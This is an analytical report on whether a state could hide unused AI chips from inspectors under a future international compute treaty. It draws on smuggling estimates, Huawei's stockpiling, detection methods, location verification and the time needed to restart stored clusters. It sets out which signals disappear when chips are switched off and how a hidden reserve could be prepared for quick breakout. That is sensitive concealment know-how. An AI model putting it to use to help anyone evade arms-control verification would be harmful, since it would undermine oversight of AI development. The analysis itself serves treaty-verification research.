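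|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
| CNAS and ChinaTalk together | 2024–25 | 378,000 (191,000–1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024–25 | 466,000 (211,000–1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The combined CNAS and ChinaTalk figure is coincidentally also just over 450,000, but in H100e. The chip counts are fairly close, but Epoch AI's computing total is higher, mostly because Epoch AI thinks smugglers moved more of the newest chips.

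### Smuggled chips and a treaty reserve

Very few of the chips in the 660,000 H100e total are likely to be idle, so it shouldn't be read as the size of a Chinese reserve. Buyers paid well over the normal price for these chips, sometimes twice as much, and had little reason to do that for hardware they didn't plan to use.

Smugglers were also hiding the chips from the US government rather than from China's. In court records quoted by Fortune (2026), an alleged smuggler told a partner to delete every reference to China because it would "draw attention from US government". Selling the chips inside China isn't illegal, and users there have often been open about them. Tom's Hardware describes plans for 39 data centres, mostly in far western China, whose operators named restricted Nvidia chips in their permit filings. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found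 Chinese universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026. Foreigners can read some of these documents, so a state that wanted to hide chips from treaty inspectors would also have to keep them out of its own paperwork.

The Chinese government seems to have actively supported the trade. Deccan Chronicle's *China's Spy Agency Made Advanced AI Chips Priority* (2026) reports that Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, led a group inside the ministry that helped companies acquire and smuggle advanced chips. The story comes from the *New York Times*, which interviewed current and former officials in Asia, the US and Europe, according to Faisal's *China's Spy Agency Ran a Secret Two-Year Campaign* (2026). If the story is right, China already has an agency with the contacts to divert chips on a large scale. But the campaign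 was exposed after running for at least two years, and a treaty reserve might have to stay hidden for a decade.

Smuggling could still help a state build a reserve, because nobody outside China knows how many smuggled chips there are. Suppose China joined a treaty and declared 300,000 smuggled H100e. That figure is within Epoch AI's range, so American analysts would have no firm grounds for calling it false. If the true number were 660,000, China would have a hidden reserve of 360,000. The possible size of a reserve therefore depends more on the width of the range than on its median, and further research on smuggling could narrow the range before any treaty begins.

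### Stockpiling before export controls

Export controls have already given companies a reason to hoard before a deadline. In the clearest example, news of American plans to restrict high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, leaked almost six months before the rules took effect in December 2024. IFP, an American think tank, reports that the Chinese technology company Huawei used the time to stockpile a year's supply.

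Huawei had also broken American rules by using shell companies to buy more than two million advanced chip dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, from TSMC. IFP estimated that Huawei's stocks of parts might be enough for about a million of its Ascend 910C chips, each with around 60 per cent of an H100's performance at running trained models. Together, those chips would match about 600,000 H100s at that work, which is close to Epoch AI's median estimate for all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

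In early 2025 three other Chinese companies, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, had orders outstanding for over 1.3 million H20 chips, worth more than $16 billion. The orders would have more than doubled China's stock of that model, but the US government blocked the exports before Nvidia could deliver them all. The H20 is about 20 per cent faster than an H100 at running models but is poor for training, and Epoch AI counts almost $18 billion of earlier H20 imports as only 220,000 H100e. Counting the chips in a hoard of H20s would therefore greatly overstate its usefulness for breakout.

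These cases make some hoarding before a treaty look very likely. Six months' warning was enough for Huawei to build up a year's supply of a scarce part, and talks on a compute treaty would probably take longer than that and attract more attention. A state might not even need to buy more chips, because it could move ones it already had out of the data centres that inspectors would later visit.

Hoarding chips in secret is harder. Huawei could buy memory legally before the deadline, but the sellers knew what they had sold. It used shell companies to buy dies from TSMC, but the purchases were still discovered and exposed TSMC to a possible fine of $1 billion. Buyers have also been competing for nearly every chip Nvidia can make, so a very large extra order would leave other customers short, and they might ask why. Treaty negotiators could therefore demand sales records from before the talks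 began, when states had less reason to hide their purchases.

Huawei's example also shows a gap in any treaty that counts only finished chips. Dies and memory are compact and easy to store, and a census of AI chips would miss them. But they can't be used for training until someone packages them together, so monitoring packaging plants would catch much of this kind of cheating.

### Forecasts for a treaty

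Two groups have estimated how much computing power could stay hidden once a treaty was in force. Aaron Scher of MIRI, the lead author of its draft treaty, guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100e would escape monitoring, but stresses that nobody knows. Some of these would be AI chips that a state had hidden in advance. Others might be gaming processors bought in bulk and modified, though Scher thinks such purchases would be easy to notice. He expects the number to fall over time as chips break and searches continue. Chips held in reserve would break more slowly, because much of the wear comes from use.

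The AI Futures Project made a more formal estimate for Plan A, in a supplement on covert projects. It estimated how much computing power China could divert if it started a year before the deal and the US carried out Plan A's policies, with both countries acting competently. The diversion counts as successful if the US never gets unambiguous evidence of a violation, even if it has strong suspicions. The median estimate is about 0.5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the start of the deal, with an 80 per cent confidence interval of 0.1 to 1.4 per cent.

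The number of chips that could go missing is that share multiplied by the world's stock. Plan A assumes a stock of about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, roughly nine times the total that Epoch AI's smuggling study implies for the end of 2025. On that assumption, the range is 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e, with a median of one million.

The supplement has also given the median as 1.5 million H100e, which is 0.75 per cent of 200 million. The most likely explanation is timing, since AI Futures Project has the US and China reach their deal in 2029 but not necessarily in January. If the world stock kept growing at the pace implied by the figures above, it would pass 300 million by late summer, and 0.5 per cent of that is 1.5 million. This explanation is reconstructed from the published numbers, and a revision of the model between versions could also account for the gap.

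The forecasters' median for what China could divert before any chance of later detection is 1.5 million H100e. In a branch of the story where a covert project goes ahead, they chose a smaller figure of 500,000 H100e, which is 0.25 per cent of the stock at the start of 2029. That figure is the size of one imagined project, and it is well inside their range.

| Figure | What it measures | Share of 200 million H100e |
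|---|---|---|
| 200,000–2.8 million H100e | Plan A's 80 per cent range, using the stock at the start of 2029 | 0.1–1.4% |
| 1.5 million H100e | Plan A's median diversion, before later detection | 0.75% (0.5% of 300 million) |
| 500,000 H100e | The covert project in one branch of the story | 0.25% |

Scher's numbers are much lower than Plan A's mostly because the world has far fewer chips now than Plan A expects in 2029. Applying Plan A's range for the hidden share to the 20.2 million chips in Koopmanschap and Barten's count, and treating each chip as roughly one H100e, gives about 20,000 to 280,000 hidden H100e, which is entirely within Scher's guess. If both estimates are roughly right, a treaty signed soon would leave a much smaller hidden stock than the same treaty signed in 2029, though the hidden share might be the same.

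The smuggling figures suggest that Plan A's range could be too low. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved about 480,000 H100e into China in 2025, or roughly 2 per cent of the world's stock at the end of that year. This is above the top of Plan A's range, and it happened while the US was trying to stop it. Much of the trade left evidence, including the Supermicro indictment, so not all of it would pass Plan A's test. But that indictment became public only after the chips had gone, and a state preparing a reserve would need to keep it secret only until the deal was signed, when it would already have the chips.

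Plan A's forecasters would reply that they assumed competent American enforcement, which has not been the norm so far. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts that governments could meet this standard. Plan A aims to have about 99 per cent of the world's AI computing power declared and fitted with monitoring equipment, but Friedman points out that the project's own assessment lists much of the necessary work as behind schedule or not started. The parties would also have to trust each other's first declarations, and a state with a hidden reserve would leave it out of its declaration. Even if the 99 per cent target were met, 2 million of the 200 million H100e in Plan A's scenario for 2029 would remain outside the system. That is almost twice the present capacity of Colossus 2.

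## Whether unused chips are harder to find

Inspectors could look for undeclared chips by searching for the buildings that hold them, or by tracking chips from the factory and noting which ones never reach a monitored site. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking the chips. They argue that secret data centres may be hard to find, and that developers are learning to spread one training run across many sites, so no single site has to be large. The chip supply chain involves few companies, so it is easier to watch. Their case is stronger for unused chips, because most ways of finding a data centre only work if the chips are running.

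| What inspectors sense | Typical methods | Signal with the chips off? |
|---|---|---|
| Heat and cooling equipment | Satellite and aircraft images | No heat, and no need for cooling equipment |
| Electricity use | Utility records | No |
| Vibration, noise and network traffic | Sensors near the building, signals intelligence | No |
| Purchases and shipments | Sales, customs and company records | Yes |
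| The chip itself | Timed signals to trusted servers | Only silence, which matters if the chip is on a register |
| People | Whistleblowers, interviews, spies | Yes, though fewer people may know |

The entries for unpowered chips are mostly inferred from how each method works, while the measurements come from working sites. Koopmanschap and Barten analysed operating facilities. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on the use of thousands of chips for several months, though it also lists hidden collections of chips as something inspectors would have to rule out.

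### Heat and electricity

Data centres look different from other buildings mainly because of their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten worked out how this difference fades as sites get smaller.

| Size of working site | Power | Cooling equipment | What else looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Few buildings of the same size |
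| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | A large share of commercial buildings |

A site with 10,000 H100e needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor. About 43 per cent of US commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3 per cent of smaller ones do, so a row of towers beside such a small building is unusual. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that working sites of about 10,000 H100e are mostly detectable when nobody is hiding them, and that smaller ones are much harder to detect. If a state is hiding its sites, they don't think inspectors could rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, although concealing 100,000 would be difficult.

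The 10-megawatt figure comes from a satellite-image classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. It found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts. The sample had none between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the real limit could be anywhere in that range. Even a classifier that caught half of all small sites would still miss all four about 6 per cent of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

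Electricity records have a similar weakness. A utility can easily see a 10-megawatt load that never varies, but aluminium smelters, chip factories, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also have such loads. The US alone has millions of customers with loads comparable to 0.1 megawatts. Inspectors would also need the utility's cooperation, and its records cover only the electricity that customers buy from the grid.

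Seismic and acoustic sensors can detect the compressors and fans of a working site, even underground, but only from nearby, so they are useful for confirming a suspicion rather than searching a country. Network traffic is a weak clue even when chips are running, because most of the data in a training run stays inside the building.

Chips that are switched off produce none of these signals. Servers in storage give off no heat, however many there are, so a hidden reserve has no equivalent of the 10,000 H100e threshold. A larger reserve takes up more floor space, but large warehouses are common.

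The difference also grows with time. A working site is exposed to every passing satellite for as long as it runs. A store of unused chips produces most of its evidence while the state is buying and moving them, and very little afterwards.

### Purchase and shipping records

Chips can leave a paper trail even if nobody switches them on. In the Epoch AI analysis *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian customs figures for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If the missing $3.2 billion were all AI servers at the prices in the Supermicro case, it would come to about 180,000 H100e, more than any single diversion in Epoch AI's list of alleged cases.

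*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers to trace three routes by which restricted chips probably reach China. As part of this, it traced the ownership structure behind a company that had imported $4.6 billion of chips. Treaty inspectors could ask for much more information than these analysts, who had no right to inspect.

*US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips* (Crouse, 2025) describes a Reuters report that American authorities put location trackers in the packaging of some Dell and Super Micro shipments, and sometimes inside the servers. These trackers work even when the chips are not running. But investigators have to choose the shipment in advance, so trackers are better for following a known smuggling route than for finding chips that left it years ago.

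Records usually show that chips are missing but not where they are. If the records were complete enough, inspectors could still use them to ask specific questions about a state's opening declaration. Factory tracking would help less, because it can't locate chips already in a reserve.

### What location checks can do

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes how a timed location check usually works. A trusted server at a known place sends a signal, and the chip returns proof of its identity. Nothing travels faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

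maximum distance = round-trip time × speed of light ÷ 2

If a chip replies to a server within 10 milliseconds, it is within 1,500 kilometres of that server. It is probably much closer, because real networks are slower than light. A chip that should be in Malaysia and replies that quickly to a server there can't be in Beijing.

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, is the most thorough recent assessment of these checks. It concludes that the best way to enforce American export controls would be a central system of timed signals, with physical inspections to follow up leads. The system would be affordable, but its cost would be "non-trivial". Feldgoise told Tavenner that the team had simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and that physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals. The team rejected methods such as GPS and video inspections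 because they were not secure enough. CSET also warns that even timed signals have "significant shortcomings" that have received too little attention.

CSET's assessment applies less well to hidden reserves because it concerned smuggled chips, which buyers will eventually run, while a state would leave its reserve unused. The toughest option in the Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would make a processor signal its location when it comes online, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). That requirement would not reveal chips that stay in storage.

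A chip's failure to reply can still help inspectors if they have a register of the chips that should be replying. CSET recommends making a single organisation responsible for knowing where each chip is meant to be, even after it has changed hands several times. IAPS's 2024 proposal, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, had already suggested using location data to look for stolen or missing chips.

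Chips also stop sending signals because they break or someone unplugs them. If 1 per cent of the 20.2 million chips in Koopmanschap and Barten's count stopped for these reasons each year, inspectors would have about 200,000 to explain. That is more than the 160,000 H100s in the earlier example of a frontier run. A treaty could deal with much of this problem by requiring owners to hand over broken chips, and by counting a chip as missing if it stops sending signals and its owner can't produce it.

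A chip register would have to exist before the chips disappeared, and most chips are not on one. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that newer cloud companies outside the US must use its Fleet Intelligence software to help prevent smuggling (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The system covers more than 100,000 processors, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, or about half a per cent of the AI chips Koopmanschap and Barten counted. Coverage could be far wider by the time anyone signs a treaty. But if a state built its reserve from chips that no system had ever covered, inspectors would learn nothing from those chips' failure to report.

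Sources disagree somewhat about how ready the technology is. In March 2026 the American chip industry's trade association called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. Transformer reports a successful demonstration with H100 chips. But stopping smugglers is easier than stopping a government, and Scher and Thiergart think chips would probably need better protection against tampering before states could rely on remote checks.

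Some data centres also stay off the internet for legitimate security reasons. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, says companies could use periodic on-site audits for those. A treaty would need the same exception, and inspectors would have to count the chips at those sites by hand.

### People and inspections

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself. Three use equipment: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data moving between them, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Satellite images are only a supplement. The equipment can check what known chips are doing but can't reveal a store that inspectors have never found, so finding one would depend mostly on the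 three layers based on people.

Those layers need the least new technology, but Baker and colleagues describe their effectiveness as unclear, because it depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain. A very simple model shows why the number matters. If everyone who knows the secret has the same independent chance of revealing it each year, then:

chance of keeping the secret = (1 − yearly chance that one person reveals it)^(number of people × years)

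Suppose each person who knows a secret has a 0.1 per cent chance of revealing it in any year, a figure chosen only for illustration. A secret known to 100 people then has a 37 per cent chance of lasting ten years. With 1,000 people, it has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance. The real yearly risk per person could be much lower in a closed state. The Soviet biological weapons programme was large, yet it ran for 17 years under the ban before a defector from it reached the West.

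MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) makes a similar argument about the number of people involved. If a state secretly trained a model on tens of thousands of small, scattered groups of chips, technicians would have to visit every group for setup and maintenance, and MIRI thinks it would be impossible to guarantee that no technician would report it. This is a good argument that such training would be hard to hide, but it is much weaker for a store of unused chips, which needs guards and perhaps a few engineers.

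Hiding unused chips still requires accomplices. People have to buy the chips, move them and leave them out of the declaration, and those people would still know about it years later. Leaving the chips unused nearly eliminates their heat and electricity use, but it reduces the number of people involved by less.

MIRI argues that the parties would locate nearly all existing chips when the agreement began, leaving a state "little room" to hold any back. Plan A's forecasters also expect the hidden share to be small, but in their scenario it still comes to a million H100e or more.

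Inspections work equally well on running and unpowered chips once inspectors are in the right room. Scher and Thiergart say that inspectors could start immediately with simple methods, such as counting the chips in declared data centres and installing cameras to check that none leave. MIRI has also tightened its draft rule to cover any group of chips with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s, even if the chips are slow. An inspector could work out the amount of memory from the chips' model numbers without turning anything on.

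The hard part of finding unused chips is choosing where to inspect. MIRI's proposal would let the US and China demand inspections of suspicious sites as well as random ones. A working data centre may look suspicious by itself, but a warehouse of unused chips probably won't, so inspectors would need a tip or a lead from the records.

A large, legal store of unused chips exists. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story from November, reports that about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips are sitting in Hong Kong because the Chinese government has not approved large-scale imports. An H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100, so a single cluster of all these chips could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about 24 days at 40 per cent utilisation.

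Reuters was the first to report the size of this stockpile, more than half a million idle chips, which it learned from two people familiar with the matter. This fits the view that human sources would matter most for finding a hidden reserve. But it is limited evidence, because the American government had approved sales of the chips, Nvidia presumably knew what it had shipped, and no inspectors were searching.

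### Buildings ready for a breakout

To break out quickly with chips stored in a warehouse, a state would also need a building ready with enough power and cooling, and that building would show some of the visible signs of an active data center. At Koopmanschap and Barten's ratio of about one kilowatt per H100, a frontier run on 160,000 H100s would need roughly 160 megawatts. Clymer's classifier found every site above 10 megawatts.

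Cooling towers, substations and power lines look much the same from above whether or not the chips are running. Satellite images could also show the construction, and permits might reveal the site's purpose. Unlike a working building, an idle one would look cold in infrared images and use little electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten don't discuss idle buildings, so this is an inference from what they say about cooling equipment. It suggests that a reserve that was ready to start would be much harder to hide than one that was packed away.

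How much this helps inspectors depends on how many other buildings could run the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, which probably leaves out many corporate and Chinese ones. The US also has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines, with a combined capacity of about 10,000 megawatts and up to 500 megawatts at a single site. Inspectors could work through a list that long, starting with the sites large enough for a frontier training run, but they couldn't check every warehouse in a large country.

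The treaty itself would add to the list of sites where hidden chips could be installed. If the parties moved their chips into a smaller number of monitored sites, they would leave behind data centres with power and cooling already in place. The locations of these buildings would be known, but an empty data centre is not evidence of a hidden reserve. Inspectors would have to check that it stayed empty, or the parties would have to agree to remove its electrical and cooling equipment. The cluster rule in MIRI's draft applies to chips, so an empty hall with 160 megawatts of power would not break it.

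## What it takes to put stored chips to work

Before using a stored chip in a training run, its owner has to find a building with electricity, cooling and a fast network, then install and test the chip. The owner also needs software, training data and staff who can manage a very large job. A state could prepare much of this before leaving a treaty, and how soon training could start would depend largely on how much it had prepared.

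Large cloud companies already have chips that they have nowhere to run. TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026), which draws on internal emails that Business Insider obtained, reports that Amazon receives Nvidia racks before some of its sites have the power to run them, and stores them in warehouses. Amazon expected to receive about $5 billion of racks in August 2026 and roughly $3 billion in each later month. At the prices in the Supermicro smuggling case, $3 billion buys about 170,000 H100e, slightly more than needed to repeat Grok 4's training in 90 days. The emails don't show how many racks are waiting for power at any one time.

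The data centres in question have floor space for more racks but not enough electricity to turn them on, according to 龙's *媒体爆料：连亚马逊云都“缺电”，数十亿英伟达芯片堆在仓库积灰*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Microsoft's chief executive described the same problem in a 2025 interview quoted in Techzine's *Satya Nadella*. He said that without enough finished buildings close to a power supply, a company may have "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in".

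### From the warehouse to a working cluster

The servers for a frontier run on 160,000 H100s need about 200 megawatts. This is more than the 160 megawatts implied by Koopmanschap and Barten's rough ratio of one kilowatt per chip, but still not much for a large country. San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average, according to Epoch AI. Bringing that much power to one building is the hard part, because it takes substations, transformers and heavy cables. To save time at Colossus 2, xAI installed gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly because it expected faster approval there. Epoch AI found the turbines in place but not fully connected in early September 2025, and apparently connected six weeks later.

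A government could take electricity from other users. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, studied a hypothetical US national project that needed 7.4 gigawatts, about 37 times as much as the run above. They thought the US could supply it by using the Defense Production Act to put the project's orders first and requisition electricity from nearby power plants. A state breaking out openly could do something similar, but it would still have to lay the last few kilometres of cable.

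Cooling depends on the type of chip. An ordinary data centre commonly supplies about 10 kilowatts to each rack, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. A server with eight H100s draws about 10.2 kilowatts, so an ordinary site might manage one server per rack, and 160,000 H100s would fill 20,000 racks. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips come in racks of 72 that each draw over 100 kilowatts and need liquid cooling. About 900 of those racks would match the computing power of the 160,000 H100s. A reserve of Blackwell chips would take up less space in a warehouse but be much harder to install in a building designed for something else.

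The chips also have to exchange results constantly during training, so a reserve without network equipment would be of little use. NVIDIA (2024) reported that its network at xAI's first Colossus site kept 95 per cent of its data throughput, compared with 60 per cent for standard Ethernet at that scale. NVIDIA was comparing its own product with the alternative, and the gap may be smaller in practice. Even so, a state would be wise to store switches and cables with its chips, or better still, complete racks. According to Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories*, xAI used standard racks with built-in servers and liquid cooling, so it could repeat the same unit across the building.

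Once everything is connected, engineers have to find the faulty parts. Meta's technical report on its Llama 3 models lists 419 unexpected interruptions, most of them due to hardware, in 54 days of training on about 16,000 H100s in 2024. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 160,000 would stop about every 19 minutes. Large runs can continue after an interruption because the software regularly saves its progress and restarts from the last save, but that software also needs testing.

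A state can do nearly all of this work in advance. It can put up the building, connect the power, lay the network cables, store copies of the software and training data on disks, and test the racks in small batches. But it can't test the whole cluster at full load without using as much electricity and giving off as much heat as a real training run. Some faults appear only when tens of thousands of chips work together, so a state that had tested only small batches should expect some trouble in the first weeks.

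### How long recent projects took

xAI's first Colossus site, in Memphis, is the fastest well-documented case. xAI and Nvidia built the facility and its cluster of 100,000 Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, in 122 days in 2024. Training began 19 days after the first rack arrived. Epoch AI puts only 25,000 H100e at the site on 11 August of that year and 100,000 on 2 September, so xAI may have started training on part of the cluster while workers were still installing the rest.

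xAI saved time by taking over a dormant industrial building. It says it then doubled the cluster in about 92 more days. Epoch AI dates the doubled cluster to mid-February 2025, five and a half months after the first 100,000 chips, so the 92 days may leave out some of the preparation.

Few others have built as quickly as xAI. Berg and Ho write that 16 months would usually be very impressive for a project of this kind, and xAI had reportedly been told to expect two years. xAI had Nvidia's engineers on site and could buy whatever it needed on the open market. A state leaving a treaty might have neither advantage, and its rivals might try to stop the work.

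| Project | Starting point | What it achieved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, installation only | First rack arrives | Training begins | 19 days |
| Colossus 1, expansion | Working site | About 100,000 more chips | About 92 days, according to xAI |
| Colossus 1, whole project | Dormant industrial building | 100,000 chips | 122 days |
| Colossus 2, first cluster | Land clearing beside an existing building | 278,000 H100e | Under 8 months |
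| Colossus 2, to June 2026 | The same | 1.11 million H100e | 15½ months |
| Stargate Abilene | Start of construction | 1.2 gigawatts | About 2 years (planned) |

Even xAI took longer than it expected to bring Colossus 2 to one gigawatt of total power. In November 2025, Epoch AI reported that the company expected to reach that level within 12 months of starting construction. By Epoch AI's later estimates, the site's computing equipment had 490 megawatts in early April 2026, more than 13 months after land clearing began, and 946 megawatts in mid-June. Total power is typically about 1.3 times the power for computing equipment, so the site passed one gigawatt between those dates, one to four months late. Across the sites Epoch AI was tracking in 2025, reaching one gigawatt took, or was projected to take, 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction.

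The expected opening of two later buildings at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has also slipped, from July to November, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026). Construction executives have complained of too few electricians and pipe fitters, according to Tom's Hardware, though the companies behind the Stargate sites say they are on schedule. Amazon is paying for worker housing in West Texas because both trades are scarce there.

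Analysts disagree about how common delays are. TechSpot reports an estimate by the research firm Sightline Climate that 30 to 50 per cent of the AI data centres due to open in the US in 2026 will be late or cancelled, mainly because electrical equipment and power are hard to get. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, dismisses such claims. Its own forecast of what the largest cloud companies would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 had changed by only about 1 per cent in six months.

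The two firms may be measuring different things. Sightline counted planned projects, and less than a third of their capacity was under construction. SemiAnalysis's 1 per cent covers the richest and most experienced builders. A government that could put its own orders first would probably do better than the average developer, but planning on matching xAI would be optimistic.

### Three states of readiness

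A state could keep its chips in crates with no site for them, keep them beside an empty building that already has power and cooling, or install the whole cluster and switch it off. The estimates below cover only the delay before training starts. They are inferences from the commercial projects above, since no one has published a test of a hidden reserve.

| State of readiness | Work left to do | Closest evidence | Estimated delay |
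|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in crates, no site | Building, power, cooling, network, installation, testing | 122 days for Colossus 1; about 2 years for Abilene | 4 months to 2 years |
| Chips beside an empty powered building | Installation, network connections, testing | 19 days for Colossus 1; about 92 days for its expansion | 3 weeks to 5 months |
| Installed cluster, switched off | Restart, repairs, testing | No documented case | A few days to several weeks |

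The five-month figure comes from Epoch AI, which assumes 150 days between a finished roof and first operation when it has no better information. Those 150 days include fitting out the interior, installing racks and connecting the network, so a fully equipped building should need less time. Large installations can go quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio grew from 92,000 H100e in mid-October 2025 to 410,000 in mid-January 2026. At that pace, installing 160,000 H100e would take about seven weeks.

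Companies have strong reasons to run their chips, so there is no good commercial comparison for an installed cluster that has been idle for years. The 19 days at Colossus 1 included installation, so restarting an idle cluster should be faster if the equipment still works. But Colossus 1 used new parts, while a state restarting a cluster after several years might find failed power supplies or leaking coolant pipes. Repairing them could take longer than installing new racks.

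A state with chips in crates could start using them months sooner, perhaps more than a year sooner, if it prepared a building in advance. Installing the chips in advance as well would probably save only a few more weeks, and inspectors who entered the building would then find a complete illegal cluster instead of an empty hall.

Money would not be much of an obstacle. Epoch AI estimates that a typical AI data centre costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. Without that hardware, a 200-megawatt site would cost about $2.8 billion, a little under half the price of its chips and servers. The state could also take over an existing data centre, such as one emptied under the treaty, and avoid most of the construction.

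### Wear in use and in storage

MIRI expects the number of unmonitored chips to fall partly because "with time and use, chips burn out and break", though it knows of no good estimates of how long this takes. In the Llama 3 figures, Meta attributed 220 interruptions to faulty processors or their memory, which gives a rough failure rate of about 9 per cent a year for chips in use. Permanent losses are probably lower, because a restart or a simple repair fixes many such faults.

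Even if 9 per cent of the chips wore out each year, a large hidden stock would stay useful for a long time. Aaron Scher's highest guess was that 500,000 H100e might escape monitoring. If all of them ran constantly and nobody replaced the broken ones, about 195,000 would be left after ten years, still enough to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in under 90 days. MIRI's argument is stronger at the low end of Scher's range, where a covert project would start with few chips and struggle to replace them.

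The argument is much weaker for chips in storage. Heat, temperature changes and electric current cause much of the wear on a processor, and all three stop when the power is off. Moisture still corrodes metal contacts, small batteries go flat, and seals and some electrical components deteriorate. A careful owner could slow the corrosion with dry, sealed packaging and keep spares for the cheaper parts. If storage destroyed 1 per cent of the chips each year, a figure chosen only for illustration, about 450,000 of Scher's 500,000 H100e would remain after ten years.

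Long storage of AI chips is largely untested. Nvidia began shipping the H100 in late 2022, so none has yet been stored for even five years. Owners of stored chips would at least have to check them before use. When American export rules left Nvidia with H20 chips it couldn't sell in China, Alan Amling, a supply-chain professor, told Fortune (2025) that they would end up in landfill because "repurposing, retesting and requalifying" them wasn't worth the cost. He meant that Nvidia had more profitable things to do. A state that had hidden chips for a decade would pay for the tests, but they would add to the delay.

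### How quickly a reserve becomes outdated

How much relative value a reserve loses, even if all its chips still work, depends on what it is compared with:

relative value = share of chips still working ÷ (yearly growth factor)^years

Suppose a state hides enough chips to complete one frontier training run in 90 days, and none of them break. If the computing power used for such runs kept growing fivefold a year, a frontier run three years later would be 125 times larger. The reserve could do only 0.8 per cent of it in 90 days and would need about 31 years to finish.

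Chips improve much more slowly. Berg and Ho assume that performance per dollar grows by a factor of 1.3 a year. ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?* describes an Epoch AI study of 500 AI supercomputers, in which performance per chip and the number of chips in the leading systems each grew by a factor of 1.6 a year. Most of the growth in frontier training therefore comes from companies buying more chips and running them for longer.

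| What the reserve is compared with | Yearly growth | Value after 3 years | Value after 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier training run | 5× | 0.8% | 0.006% |
| Largest single data centre | 3.3× (doubling every 7 months) | 2.8% | 0.08% |
| The same number of new chips | 1.6× | 24% | 6% |
| New chips for the same money | 1.3× | 46% | 21% |
| A frontier frozen by treaty, with 1% of chips lost each year | None | 97% | 94% |

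The six-year figure for frontier training is an extreme case. Fivefold annual growth for six years from Grok 4's level would produce a training run of about 8 × 10^30 FLOP. Berg and Ho estimated that even an American national project, with a budget as large a share of the economy as the Apollo programme's, could reach only about 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027. Growth will probably slow before a reserve loses that much of its value. But even on the three-year figure, a state that expected growth to continue would have little reason to store chips.

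If a treaty froze the frontier, a reserve large enough to match the biggest training run before the treaty would keep nearly all its value, apart from breakage. It could become more useful if algorithms kept improving, because the same chips could then train a more capable model. At the historical rate of about threefold a year, three years of gains in algorithmic efficiency would make the reserve equivalent to one about 27 times larger using the old methods. The research restrictions in MIRI's draft would slow that progress if they worked.

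Under Plan A, a reserve of hidden chips would keep its value only until permitted training resumed, so a state that expected the deal to last might want to use the chips early or not hide them at all.

Old chips can still be useful. In October 2026, a Goldman Sachs trader quoted by 龙 said that H100s, and even the A100s Nvidia introduced in 2020, were still earning good rents. Those rents partly reflect a shortage of chips with electricity to run them, so an A100 may be much less useful than a new chip, but companies still find work for six-year-old designs when they can't get enough new ones. A state whose declared chips had been destroyed would face a similar shortage.

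### Staff and software

A state could store the chips with a complete working copy of the software the cluster needed, from the drivers that control the processors to the program that manages the training run, and that copy should work on the same hardware years later. But it wouldn't include methods others had developed since, and newer programs might no longer support the old chips. Engineers would then have to adapt one to the other. The AI systems that MIRI's draft would still allow could help with this.

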